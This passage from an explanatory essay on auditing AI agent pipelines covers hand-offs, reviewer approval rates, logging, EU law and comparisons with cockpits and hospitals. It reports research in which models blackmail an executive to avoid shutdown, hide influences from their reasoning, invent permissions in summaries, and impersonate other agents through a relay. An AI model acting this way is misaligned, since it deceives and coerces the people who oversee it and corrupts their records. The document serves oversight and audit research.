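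The investigators acknowledge part of this in a note to their report. They write that their awareness that the work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for bringing them in while its own inquiry was still under way, and call the exercise an excellent precedent. Their experience gives that view some support. They had offered to publish from the incomplete transcripts as long as they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI later supplied the larger set that changed their understanding of the incident.

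To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the published report paraphrases some of the others. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers cannot verify this without the transcripts, which remain with OpenAI.

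## Hand-offs between models and people

At OpenAI, early warnings about the message boards did not reach the people in charge. Ordinary pipelines have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Someone tells the agents what to do, and later an agent gives a person a summary, a recommendation or a request for approval. People can only correct what reaches them, so an auditor has to follow information in both directions.

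### A hiring decision

In a hypothetical example, a hospital receives 400 applications for a payroll job. The recruiter tells an orchestrating agent to find people who have run payroll for a large employer, and adds that a career break is fine. The orchestrating agent sends a screening agent a request for applicants with "recent experience of a large payroll". The screening agent picks 20 applicants, a writing agent summarises them, and the recruiter chooses five to interview. One applicant ran payroll for 6,000 staff for twelve years, then spent three years caring for a parent. The screening agent leaves her out because her experience is not recent.

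The recruiter made the final decision, but based it on facts that models had selected. She never saw 380 of the applications, and this one was dropped because of a word she did not write.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) studies how a user's requirements can be dropped or changed as they pass through several messages written by models. It cites several 2026 studies in which constraints were lost when work was divided among agents, even without an attacker. In one, stating the constraints explicitly reduced privacy leaks, but a fixed data format did not reliably work better than ordinary prose.

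To test who or what determined the hospital's shortlist, an auditor needs four records:

- **The evidence available:** all 400 applications as they arrived, and the recruiter's instruction in her own words.
- **What the models dropped:** each rewritten version of the instruction, the applicants each agent left out, and the facts missing from each summary.
- **What the reviewer saw:** the summaries as they appeared on her screen, in their original order, and a list of the applications she opened.
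- **What the reviewer changed:** the criteria and the shortlist before and after her edits, with any reasons she gave.

With these records, the auditor can find the last place where the applicant's twelve years of experience appear and choose a test to match.

| Last place the fact appears | Likely explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The application | An agent dropped it | Rerun the screening with the recruiter's original words |
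| A part of the summary that the recruiter did not open | The fact reached her screen, but she did not read it | Show other recruiters the same summary with that part open |
| A part that she opened | She weighed it, overlooked it or did not need it | Give other recruiters the summary with and without the fact |

The auditor can also estimate how many suitable applicants the recruiter missed. Suppose another recruiter reads a random 40 of the 380 unseen applications and would have shortlisted two. That suggests about 19 suitable applicants among the 380, almost as many as on the shortlist. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 63, so the auditor would need a larger sample for a precise figure.

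### Summaries that add permissions

A summary can also contain something that nobody said. Long-running agents have to compress their history into a summary, and the next instance of the agent continues from it. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked such summaries against a ledger of what the user had permitted. In two open-weight models, 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries contained a permission that the record did not support, and 1.2% and 2.4% contained an unsupported restriction. These rates may be too low, because the two AI readers that confirmed the errors read only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged.

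An error rate of 1.3% matters for an agent that summarises often. If the errors are independent, an agent that writes 50 summaries has about a 48% chance of inventing at least one permission.

Chu then replaced the false permissions with neutral filler and reran the next agent from the same point. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu had not planned the first comparison in advance, and the second drop is small enough to be due to chance. The false restrictions had less effect. A planned test found no effect, and a follow-up found one that Chu calls fragile.

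Agents can also drop the doubt attached to a claim. In the hiring pipeline, "the applicant's former manager reportedly approved the reference, not verified" might become "the former manager approved the reference". *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that ordinary hand-offs can keep a claim of authorisation while weakening or removing the warning that nobody had verified it. This sharply raised approvals of risky requests. The approvers were language models acting as safety monitors, so the result does not show how often people would do the same. Adding reminders to the text helped some models more than others and could make them refuse too much. The paper recommends storing the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim and checking that it survives each hand-off.

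### How often people approve

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, by default asks its user before it runs commands or edits files. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Claude Code auto mode* that users approve 93% of these requests. That figure does not show how carefully they read them. Let b be the share of requests that a user should refuse, c the share of those that the user catches, and f the share of good requests that the user refuses by mistake. Then

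approval rate = 1 − bc − (1 − b)f

Three very different invented reviewers all approve 93% of requests:

| Requests that deserve refusal (b) | Bad requests caught (c) | Good requests refused (f) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| 20% | 35% | 0% | 93% |
| 2% | 0% | 7.1% | 93% |

To tell a reviewer who catches every error from one who catches none, the auditor has to mix requests with known errors into the normal flow and count how many the reviewer catches. The auditor has to do this on a test copy of the pipeline, where approving a bad request can do no harm.

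Approval habits also change with experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. These figures do not show which habit catches more errors.

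In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose among job applicants for 16 occupations, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Participants also had the résumés, so giving a reviewer access to the evidence does not guarantee an independent decision.

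Physicians also followed wrong advice in a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. The group that got correct advice throughout scored 84.9%, while the group whose advice had planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered accuracy there by about 23 points. Every physician had taken a course on AI, so training alone did not prevent the mistakes. The trial had no group without advice, so it does not show whether the second group would have done better without it.

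### When review helps

Whether a person improves on a model depends partly on which of them is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can tell when to overrule the AI's advice.

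MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, is the best evidence that people and AI can work well together under the right arrangement. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported results for about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest ones and one read the rest. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with almost the same rate of false alarms (1.5% and 1.4%). The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings. The software directed the radiologists' attention to the riskiest cases, but they still examined the images rather than a summary. Because the trial compared two whole arrangements, it cannot show how much the radiologists added to the software.

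The hospital's recruiter has neither advantage. She reads summaries and has no indication of which of the 380 missing applications deserve a second look. Giving her a random sample and the original documents would bring her closer to the radiologists' position.

The reviewer may also be another model. Anthropic's auto mode replaces many of the user's approvals with a model that screens each action. In Anthropic's test, this model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user asked. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that AI companies are handing review and decision-making to their own models, and urges policymakers to let independent assessors examine this. An auditor who finds "reviewed" in a log should therefore check who or what reviewed the action.

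### The choice between asking and acting

Human approval can't protect anyone if the agent never asks for it, and too many needless questions use up the reviewer's attention. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) looked inside language models for the computation that determines whether a model asks a person or acts.

In one test, a model received a one-line task, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a workspace with three items. It had to reply with either an action or a question. Each instruction was used with two workspaces, one where exactly one item matched, so a question was needless, and one where the request was ambiguous. A fixed rule with access to the right answer labelled each needless question as a point where a supervisor would have stepped in. People who judged the same cases without seeing the rule's labels agreed with it closely, scoring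 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The experiment required model families that sometimes acted on clear requests and sometimes asked needlessly, and only five of 13 did both. When the request was clear, four of them asked about 84% to 90% of the time, and the fifth, Phi-4, asked 36% of the time.

The researchers trained a probe to predict, from the activations just before the reply, whether the model would ask a question or act. They then moved the activation along the probe's learned direction, left everything else unchanged, and counted how many needless questions turned into actions. The milder change moved the activation to the average for runs in which the model had acted. The stronger change moved it past that average by the distance between the asking and acting runs.

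| Model | Where the change worked (share of the way through the layers) | Questions turned into actions, stronger change | Questions turned into actions, milder change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% | 20% |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% | 75% |

Random directions turned no questions into actions at these layers. The researchers tested them only with the milder change, so the fair comparison is with the last column, where the effect was modest in four of the five families.

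In every family, the probe could predict the model's choice at earlier layers than the ones where changing the activation affected it. In Qwen, changing the activation had no effect at layers 12 and 20, turned 23% of questions into actions at layer 24, and worked almost every time at layer 28. Part of the early signal may be the content of the prompt, since a classifier given only the prompt also predicted Qwen's choice well. The relative depth at which the change worked ranged from 55% to 81% across families, although two shared the same depth, so an auditor has to locate the decision again for each model.

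In four model families, the activations represented the request as clear even when the model was about to ask a needless question, so these questions did not usually come from misreading the request. The researchers tested in two families whether this representation affected the model's choice to ask or act. Pushing it strongly towards "clear" removed at most one of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" when the model was about to act produced a question in none of 13 cases and one of 12. In Phi-4, however, needless questions coincided with real uncertainty in the activations.

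Zavattari and colleagues also used the two probes to correct Qwen as it worked. They changed the activation only when one probe classified the request as clear and the other predicted a question. Across three runs of 200 new tasks, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, but the model also asked two to four fewer of its roughly 93 legitimate questions per run. Telling it in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made the results worse in all three runs. Training the correction permanently into the relevant layers worked reliably in Qwen but failed in three other model families and gave unstable results in Phi-4.

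An auditor with access to a model's activations could use the pair of probes to see how many of the model's questions to reviewers are unnecessary. The opposite error is more dangerous, where the model represents a request as ambiguous but acts without asking. The same probes might detect this error, but the experiments covered only unnecessary questions. A probe for ambiguity also might not detect missing permission, because the request to email every applicant can be clear even if nobody has authorised it.

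### Whether the approval fits the action and the sender is real

An agent can get valid approval for one action and then take a different one. Suppose the recruiter approves an email to 380 rejected applicants, and the list changes before the agent sends it. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) ties each approval to the exact action approved. When the researchers changed a delivery address or the person responsible for a task after approval, the system wrote no data. The evidence is thin because it comes from 28 runs on simulated services.

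An agent can also reuse an old approval. If a system returns to an earlier saved state after a fault, an already used approval may look unused, and the agent may act on it again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested three kinds of log on 240 runs that included such cases. A log in a common industry format, without lasting records of approvals, caught 23.3% of the violations and raised false alarms on 35.0% of harmless runs. A log of tool calls alone caught 16.7% and raised no false alarms. A full record of every transfer caught 98.3%, also without false alarms. The researchers designed both the full record and the test, so the record could catch a smaller share of violations they did not think of.

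These records also have to name the right sender. In a test of a clinical research pipeline, published in November 2026, agents communicated through a relay. The relay's first version blocked all 500 attempts to bypass it or break its routing policy, but a compromised agent succeeded in all 600 of its other attacks. When this agent sent messages under another agent's name, the log recorded the other agent as the sender. A second version, which tied each agent's identity to its credentials, blocked all 1,200 attacks. It added a median delay of 0.53 milliseconds per hand-off, compared with sending the message directly.

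The first version of the relay controlled where messages went but did not verify who wrote them, so even a complete log could name the wrong agent. If the hiring pipeline had this weakness, a compromised screening agent could send the recruiter a clearance in the name of the agent that checks for discrimination. She would reasonably approve the shortlist based on the false clearance, and an auditor reading the log would blame the wrong agent. The perfect scores also call for some caution. A fixed software check usually gives the same answer each time, so 600 successes against the same weakness are not much stronger evidence than a few, and 1,200 blocked attacks are little evidence about kinds of attack that nobody tried.

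*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar benefit in a simulated healthcare reimbursement system, where signing requests prevented impersonation in all 100 trials. The system's median local processing time was 5.1 milliseconds. The patient's agent wrote the authorisation on the patient's behalf, so a signature can prove that the agent sent it but not that the patient agreed to its terms. In the hiring pipeline, the equivalent safeguard would be to keep the recruiter's own words and show her how the agents had restated them.

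### What makes a pipeline auditable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. The examples here apply them to the hiring pipeline.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that an agent searched the applications, but not the search terms |
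| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows a rejection email, but not that a check had blocked an earlier draft |
| Policy checkability | Can the record show whether the agents followed the rules? | The log has no field for the recruiter's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that sent the email, but not the one that told it to |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can edit the log unnoticed |

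The paper proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, whether the rule was followed is "undecidable", however many events the log holds. For example, if the hospital forbids rejecting applicants until the recruiter has seen their qualifications, an auditor can't tell whether the agents complied without a record of what appeared on her screen.

The framework covers actions such as tool calls, approvals and delegations. A pipeline could therefore do well on all five dimensions and still have no record of a fact that a summary omitted, unless someone had written a rule that made the omission checkable. Of the four records in the hiring example, the two most likely to be missing are what the models dropped and what the reviewer saw.

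The paper also ranks four levels of protection for records. At the lowest, anyone can change an entry without detection. At the next, the system allows new entries but no changes to existing ones. At the third, each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone later changes an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. At the highest, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the record. These measures protect entries only after the system has written them, so they would not expose an entry that was false from the start, like the falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face incident. Investigators can also alter evidence by accident, which is why *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific research, has a mode in which its audit agents can only read the original record and must save their own work elsewhere.

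Keeping good records need not slow a pipeline much. *Auditable Agents* reports on a tool called Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. Aegis stopped all 48 prepared attacks, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That delay excludes the time a person takes to decide on a call that Aegis refers for review. The paper also cites 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects, but these are only indirect evidence of poor records.

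### When the logs are missing

Sometimes an auditor has only the final text, for example because someone copied it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to recover which agent wrote which part. While each agent writes, the system uses that agent's secret key to make some words slightly more likely. An auditor who has all the keys slides a window along the text, measures how well each stretch matches each agent's key, and looks for the points where the best match changes.

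In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that had only the text got 19% to 32% right. Adding the signal caused no clear loss of accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

An auditor can know who wrote a passage without knowing who caused the failure. The researchers removed the agents' names from Who&When logs, recovered them with the hidden signal and ran the three original attribution methods. The methods identified the responsible agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the signal. Guessing at random from a list of the agents scores below that range on one part of Who&When and above it on the other. An auditor with the keys has such a list, so the recovered names may be no more useful than a guess for finding the responsible agent.

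The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The researchers did not test the signal against deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. The method attributes every stretch of text to the best-matching agent, so it would attribute a sentence the recruiter typed to one of the models unless the auditor added "none of them" as an option. The auditor cannot recover missing evidence, such as the applications the agents left out, from the final text.

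### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these safeguards for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, but not a pipeline that checks a company's invoices.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must contain the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for hiring systems, so a company could keep logs without recording which facts its models did not pass on to the recruiter.

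Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that awareness and the power to overrule may not be enough for effective oversight.

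Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system. In the example, the hospital would have to monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to tell applicants that it uses the system.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

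### Which hand-offs to monitor

Software can confirm the sender, tie an approval to its action and write a protected record in milliseconds, so it makes sense to do all three at every hand-off. A person's attention is much scarcer. The auditor can rank the hand-offs competing for it by how many wrong outcomes each minute of checking would prevent:

value of a check = wrong outcomes caused by the hand-off × share the check would catch ÷ minutes the check takes

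A fault counts as causing a wrong outcome only if it would change the decision and nothing later would repair it. The auditor can use swap tests and replays to estimate this, and give extra weight to irreversible outcomes. This rule accounts for how often the hand-off fails and how long a check takes, which BRA-Audit's weights do not.

The table applies the rule to one vacancy, again with invented numbers. For example, the agents have a 5% chance of distorting the recruiter's instruction. A distortion would wrongly exclude 20 applicants, so on average one applicant is wrongly excluded.

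| Hand-off and check | Wrong outcomes per vacancy | Share caught | Minutes | Prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the screening agent: the recruiter confirms the restated criteria | 1.0 | 80% | 2 | 0.40 |
| Request to send the rejections: she compares the list with her decisions | 0.2 | 50% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Summaries of the 20 shortlisted: she reads the original applications | 2.0 | 90% | 60 | 0.03 |
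| The 380 left out: she reads every application | 3.8 | 90% | 1,140 | 0.003 |

The instruction ranks first because checking it takes two minutes and protects every applicant. The applications left out rank last, although they contain the most errors, because reading them all would take 19 hours. But the recruiter would never see those errors in her normal work, so the estimate of 3.8 could be badly wrong without anyone noticing. The hospital should therefore set aside time to read a random sample of these applications, even though the ranking would give them none. If the sample includes many suitable applicants with career breaks, the recruiter should correct the instruction and rerun the screening, which would fix more errors than reading more applications.

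## How auditing models differs from auditing people

An auditor of the hiring pipeline can ask the recruiter why she chose five applicants, but can't have her choose again with one summary changed and no memory of the first choice. The auditor can rerun the screening agent this way as often as the budget allows, but the agent's explanation may have little to do with how it chose. Some methods, including a well-known one from aviation, work on both people and models because they examine what passes between the participants rather than what happens inside them.

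### How a cockpit remembers a landing speed

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), asked how the crew of an MD-80 airliner keeps track of the speed at which to land. The right speed depends on the aircraft's weight. If the plane flies too slowly, the wings stop producing enough lift, and if it lands too fast, it may not stop on the runway. Hutchins is a pilot himself and had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit. His account is a simplified version of what crews do on nearly every landing:

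1. About half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display. In this case it is about 122,000 pounds.
2. The same pilot opens a booklet of speed cards at the page for that weight, which gives a landing speed of 128 knots, and puts it where both pilots can see it.
3. The pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them.
4. Each pilot slides a marker to 128 on the edge of their own airspeed dial.
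5. During the final approach, both pilots compare the two dials with each other and with the card.
6. At 500 feet, the pilot who is not flying calls out how far the plane is from its target speed. "Plus four" means four knots too fast.

By then the landing speed is on a card, on two dials and probably in two people's memories. The card stays valid for the life of the aircraft, the markers on the dials are valid for one approach, and the spoken number is gone as soon as the pilot has said it. The pilots hardly need to recall the number, since they can see whether the needle is near the marker. The orange marker for the target speed is about ten knots wide at its base, so pilots can also use it to check that they are within five knots of the target, though its designers never planned that use.

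Hutchins concludes that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speed. In his view, the markers replace a memory task with the easier task of judging whether two things line up, rather than improving the pilots' memories. An investigator who tested only the pilots' recall would therefore get a poor idea of how reliably the crew lands at the right speed.

Observation shows where the speed was present and how it was passed on, but not which copy a pilot used. Hutchins acknowledges that he could not tell how well or how long the pilots themselves remembered it. A researcher could learn more by running a swap test in a flight simulator, moving one marker and checking whether the pilot follows the dial, the card or memory.

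The many copies also give less protection than their number suggests, because they all come from one card. If the pilot opens the booklet at the wrong weight, both dials will match the card and all three will be wrong. The crew can catch this mistake because each card shows the weight it applies to and usually sits just below the weight display. When five agents in an AI pipeline report the same fact, an auditor should check whether they all got it from one note.

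Observing records works just as well for agents, and often better, because software can log every message. But outdated information may persist longer in a pipeline than in a cockpit. In *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) apply Hutchins's ideas to ports run partly by AI. They argue that people naturally forget details that no longer matter, while AI systems tend to keep them. For example, a port's scheduling system might keep favouring a crane because of its good record, despite recent signs of wear. They did not test this argument.

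A record can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied two research teams and their own work with agents. They point out that agents can respond only to what is available to them, while the reasons and assumptions behind a plan often stay in people's heads. Suppose someone writes "pay this supplier promptly" in a shared memory because the supplier is temporarily short of cash. An agent that reads the note a year later has the instruction but not the reason, and so does an auditor who reads only the memory. Lindley and colleagues describe their cases as illustrative and have not yet tested the framework they built from those cases.

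### Structured hand-offs in hospitals

Hospitals have tried to make hand-offs between shifts as routine as a pilot's callouts. The best-known system, I-PASS, has five parts. The departing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The arriving doctor then repeats the main points.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports on I-PASS at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Researchers counted errors in children's wards for six months, spent six months introducing the program and training the junior doctors, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. The two counts covered 10,740 admissions.

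| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that doctors could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while hand-offs still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The small changes in unpreventable harm and medication errors could be due to chance. Unpreventable harm was a useful check because better communication should not affect it.

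This is good but not conclusive evidence. Every hospital adopted the system, so the study had no control group, although it is often called a trial. Other improvements made in the same period may have contributed to the drop in errors. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in, but the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Hand-offs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six.

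A later randomised trial in six Argentine intensive care units for children had a similar result. Doctors followed the I-PASS steps much more closely after training, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both before and after. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so the trial does not rule out a benefit. Harm may have stayed the same because intensive care has other safeguards. If a monitor or a nurse supplies the fact that a doctor left out, a better hand-off passes on more information without changing the outcome.

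The read-back needs adapting for agents. A doctor who repeats the main points shows some understanding, but a model can repeat a message word for word without understanding it, because the text is still in its context. The auditor learns more by asking the receiving agent what it would do differently because of the message, and still more by running a swap test. Agents may also need an explicit rule to check their understanding. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models produced fewer conversational acts that establish understanding, such as acknowledgements and clarifying questions, than people did.

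An auditor can also test a hand-off format for agents in more detail than a hospital can test one for its staff. The I-PASS researchers introduced everything together, so they could not tell which parts mattered. With agents, an auditor could try all 32 combinations of the format's five parts on a saved case. Replaying each combination 20 times would take 640 runs.

### Asking for reasons

Interviews are the usual way to find out why a person made a decision, but people are often wrong about their own reasons. Psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied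 that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and give the reason that seems most plausible. In several experiments, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. Critics replied that the argument applies mainly to explanations given after the fact. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to if they think aloud while they work. An auditor would therefore do better to have the recruiter talk through a few summaries as she reads them than to ask her a month later why she rejected someone.

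Models have equivalents of both kinds of report. If an auditor asks a model afterwards why it acted, the model reads the transcript in a new call and writes an explanation, much like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders. A chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud, but the model then reads what it has written, so the text can affect the answer.

A chain of thought can still omit important influences. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so current models may have different rates. But the basic problem is the same as in the stockings study: an account can be sincere, or at least contain nothing false, and still leave out the cause.

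### Restarting the reasoning

An auditor can test a model's stated reasons instead of taking them on trust. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this by restarting models partway through their reasoning. In its main scenario, an email agent at a company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which many readers would take as the motive.

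Macar and colleagues collected from each of four open-weight models 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. For every sentence, they deleted it and everything after it, then let the model continue 100 times. They compared the outcomes when the model replaced the sentence with something different in meaning to the outcomes when the original sentence was there.

The simple version of this test has a flaw, because the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. The researchers therefore kept resampling whenever the idea reappeared. The number of times they had to do this is the sentence's resilience. They measured its effect only in runs where the idea never came back:

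effect of a sentence = D(P, Q) = Σ P(outcome) × log [P(outcome) / Q(outcome)]

Here P is the probability of each outcome without the idea, and Q is its probability with the sentence present. The sum runs over six outcomes, from open blackmail to accepting the shutdown. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the sentence doesn't change the probabilities.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after one to four attempts to remove them. Their effect, measured as divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003, which means they changed the chance of blackmail by at most about four percentage points. Sentences that proposed a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had a larger effect and were harder to remove. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences were mostly rationalisations.

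The experiment supports that reading of the sentences, but it does not rule out that the threat of shutdown played a part. A model could respond to the threat without writing about its survival, just as it can use a hint without mentioning it. To test the motive, an auditor would have to remove the planned shutdown from the scenario and see whether the blackmail stopped.

Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves, or took from other models or other runs, had almost no effect. The model often ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. Sentences with the same kind of meaning that the model itself had produced at that point in its reasoning worked much better, and some kinds eliminated blackmail altogether.

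That result suggests that swap tests can mislead, since they also insert text from another run. If a swapped sentence has no effect, the model may have rejected it because it did not fit. The risk is probably smaller for messages between agents, which normally come from outside the receiving agent, but an auditor can reduce it further by having the sending agent generate the replacement from slightly altered inputs.

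Restarting a model partway through its reasoning can also reveal an influence that the text never mentions. Macar and colleagues collected a model's reasoning on 40 questions where it had seen a misleading hint from "a professor" but did not mention it. They then removed the hint, gave the same model growing portions of this reasoning, and let it finish 100 times from each point. The more of the reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Across the full set of answers, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, also appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with the hint.

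If agents share their reasoning, one agent could pass on a bias in the same way. Suppose a supplier's email persuades the retrieval agent that an invoice is genuine, and the writing agent reads the retrieval agent's reasoning but not the email. The writing agent may lean towards payment even though nothing it reads mentions the supplier's claim. Deleting the email at that stage would not help. The experiment used one model continuing its own text, so an auditor would have to check whether the effect carries over to a different model.

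The method works for hiring too. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in a name suggesting their sex and race. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version, grouped similar sentences, and measured how much the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence. Calling the applicant overqualified, for example, strongly favoured rejection. The name affected which kinds of sentence the model wrote, which helped explain the difference in its decisions, although the reasoning almost never mentioned race or sex.

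Nobody can run this test on the recruiter, because she would remember the first summary when she read the second. Researchers instead show different versions to different people, as Wilson and colleagues did with biased recommendations. This measures the average effect across a group, whereas restarting a model measures the effect on a single decision.

Resampling takes many runs, however. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of thought with 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations, not counting repeated attempts to remove an idea. An auditor can do that for a few important decisions, or take fewer samples from each of many decisions, as Macar and colleagues did with the résumés.

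### Reading, copying and comparing versions

Models also allow tests that have no practical equivalent for people. One is to read their activations, with probes or with methods that trace how one internal feature affects another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, used tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate size of the sum while another determined that its last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was plausible but not what it had done. The recruiter might also give a plausible but inaccurate account of a decision, and auditors have no instrument that would reveal this.

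An auditor can also copy a model in the middle of a task and ask each copy a different question, so that no question affects the answer to another. With a human witness, an early question can suggest an answer to a later one or alter what the witness remembers. Asking 100 copies the same question shows how stable the answer is, but the copies are not independent witnesses. If the model has a fixed misconception, they will all repeat it.

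Comparing versions of a model can show where a behaviour came from. If a screening agent starts in June to reject people with career breaks, the auditor can run the same applications through the May and June versions of the model with everything else unchanged. The auditor can also compare a recruiter's decisions before and after a training course, but the applicants, her workload and her experience will have changed too. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could in principle have compared saved versions of its research model to find out whether training had taught the model to look for message boards.

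### What people can add

A person can remember things that were never recorded. The approver in the invoice pipeline, for example, may remember signing for the chairs. An agent usually starts each task with only its model's general knowledge and what the system puts in its context. Once its run ends, an auditor cannot ask that agent about information it had but did not record, and can rebuild its state only from saved inputs.

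A human recruiter is the same person from one day to the next, but "the screening agent" may mean a role, a model, a version of that model or a single run. If the provider updates the model but keeps its name, a later replay will test a different system from the one that made the decision. The log therefore has to record the exact version and settings for every call.

A doctor or an accountant can also be disciplined or lose a licence for concealing an error, and some professions require members to report certain problems. These pressures can lead an employee to disclose evidence that no log contains, but they can also lead people to hide mistakes. A company can retrain or withdraw a model, but that does not compensate anyone, and there is little reason to expect the prospect of retraining or withdrawal to influence a model as the prospect of discipline would influence a person. The people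 and organisations that built, deployed and supervised the model remain responsible, so an audit that identifies only an agent is incomplete.

The table compares what each method can show.

| Method | For people | For models |
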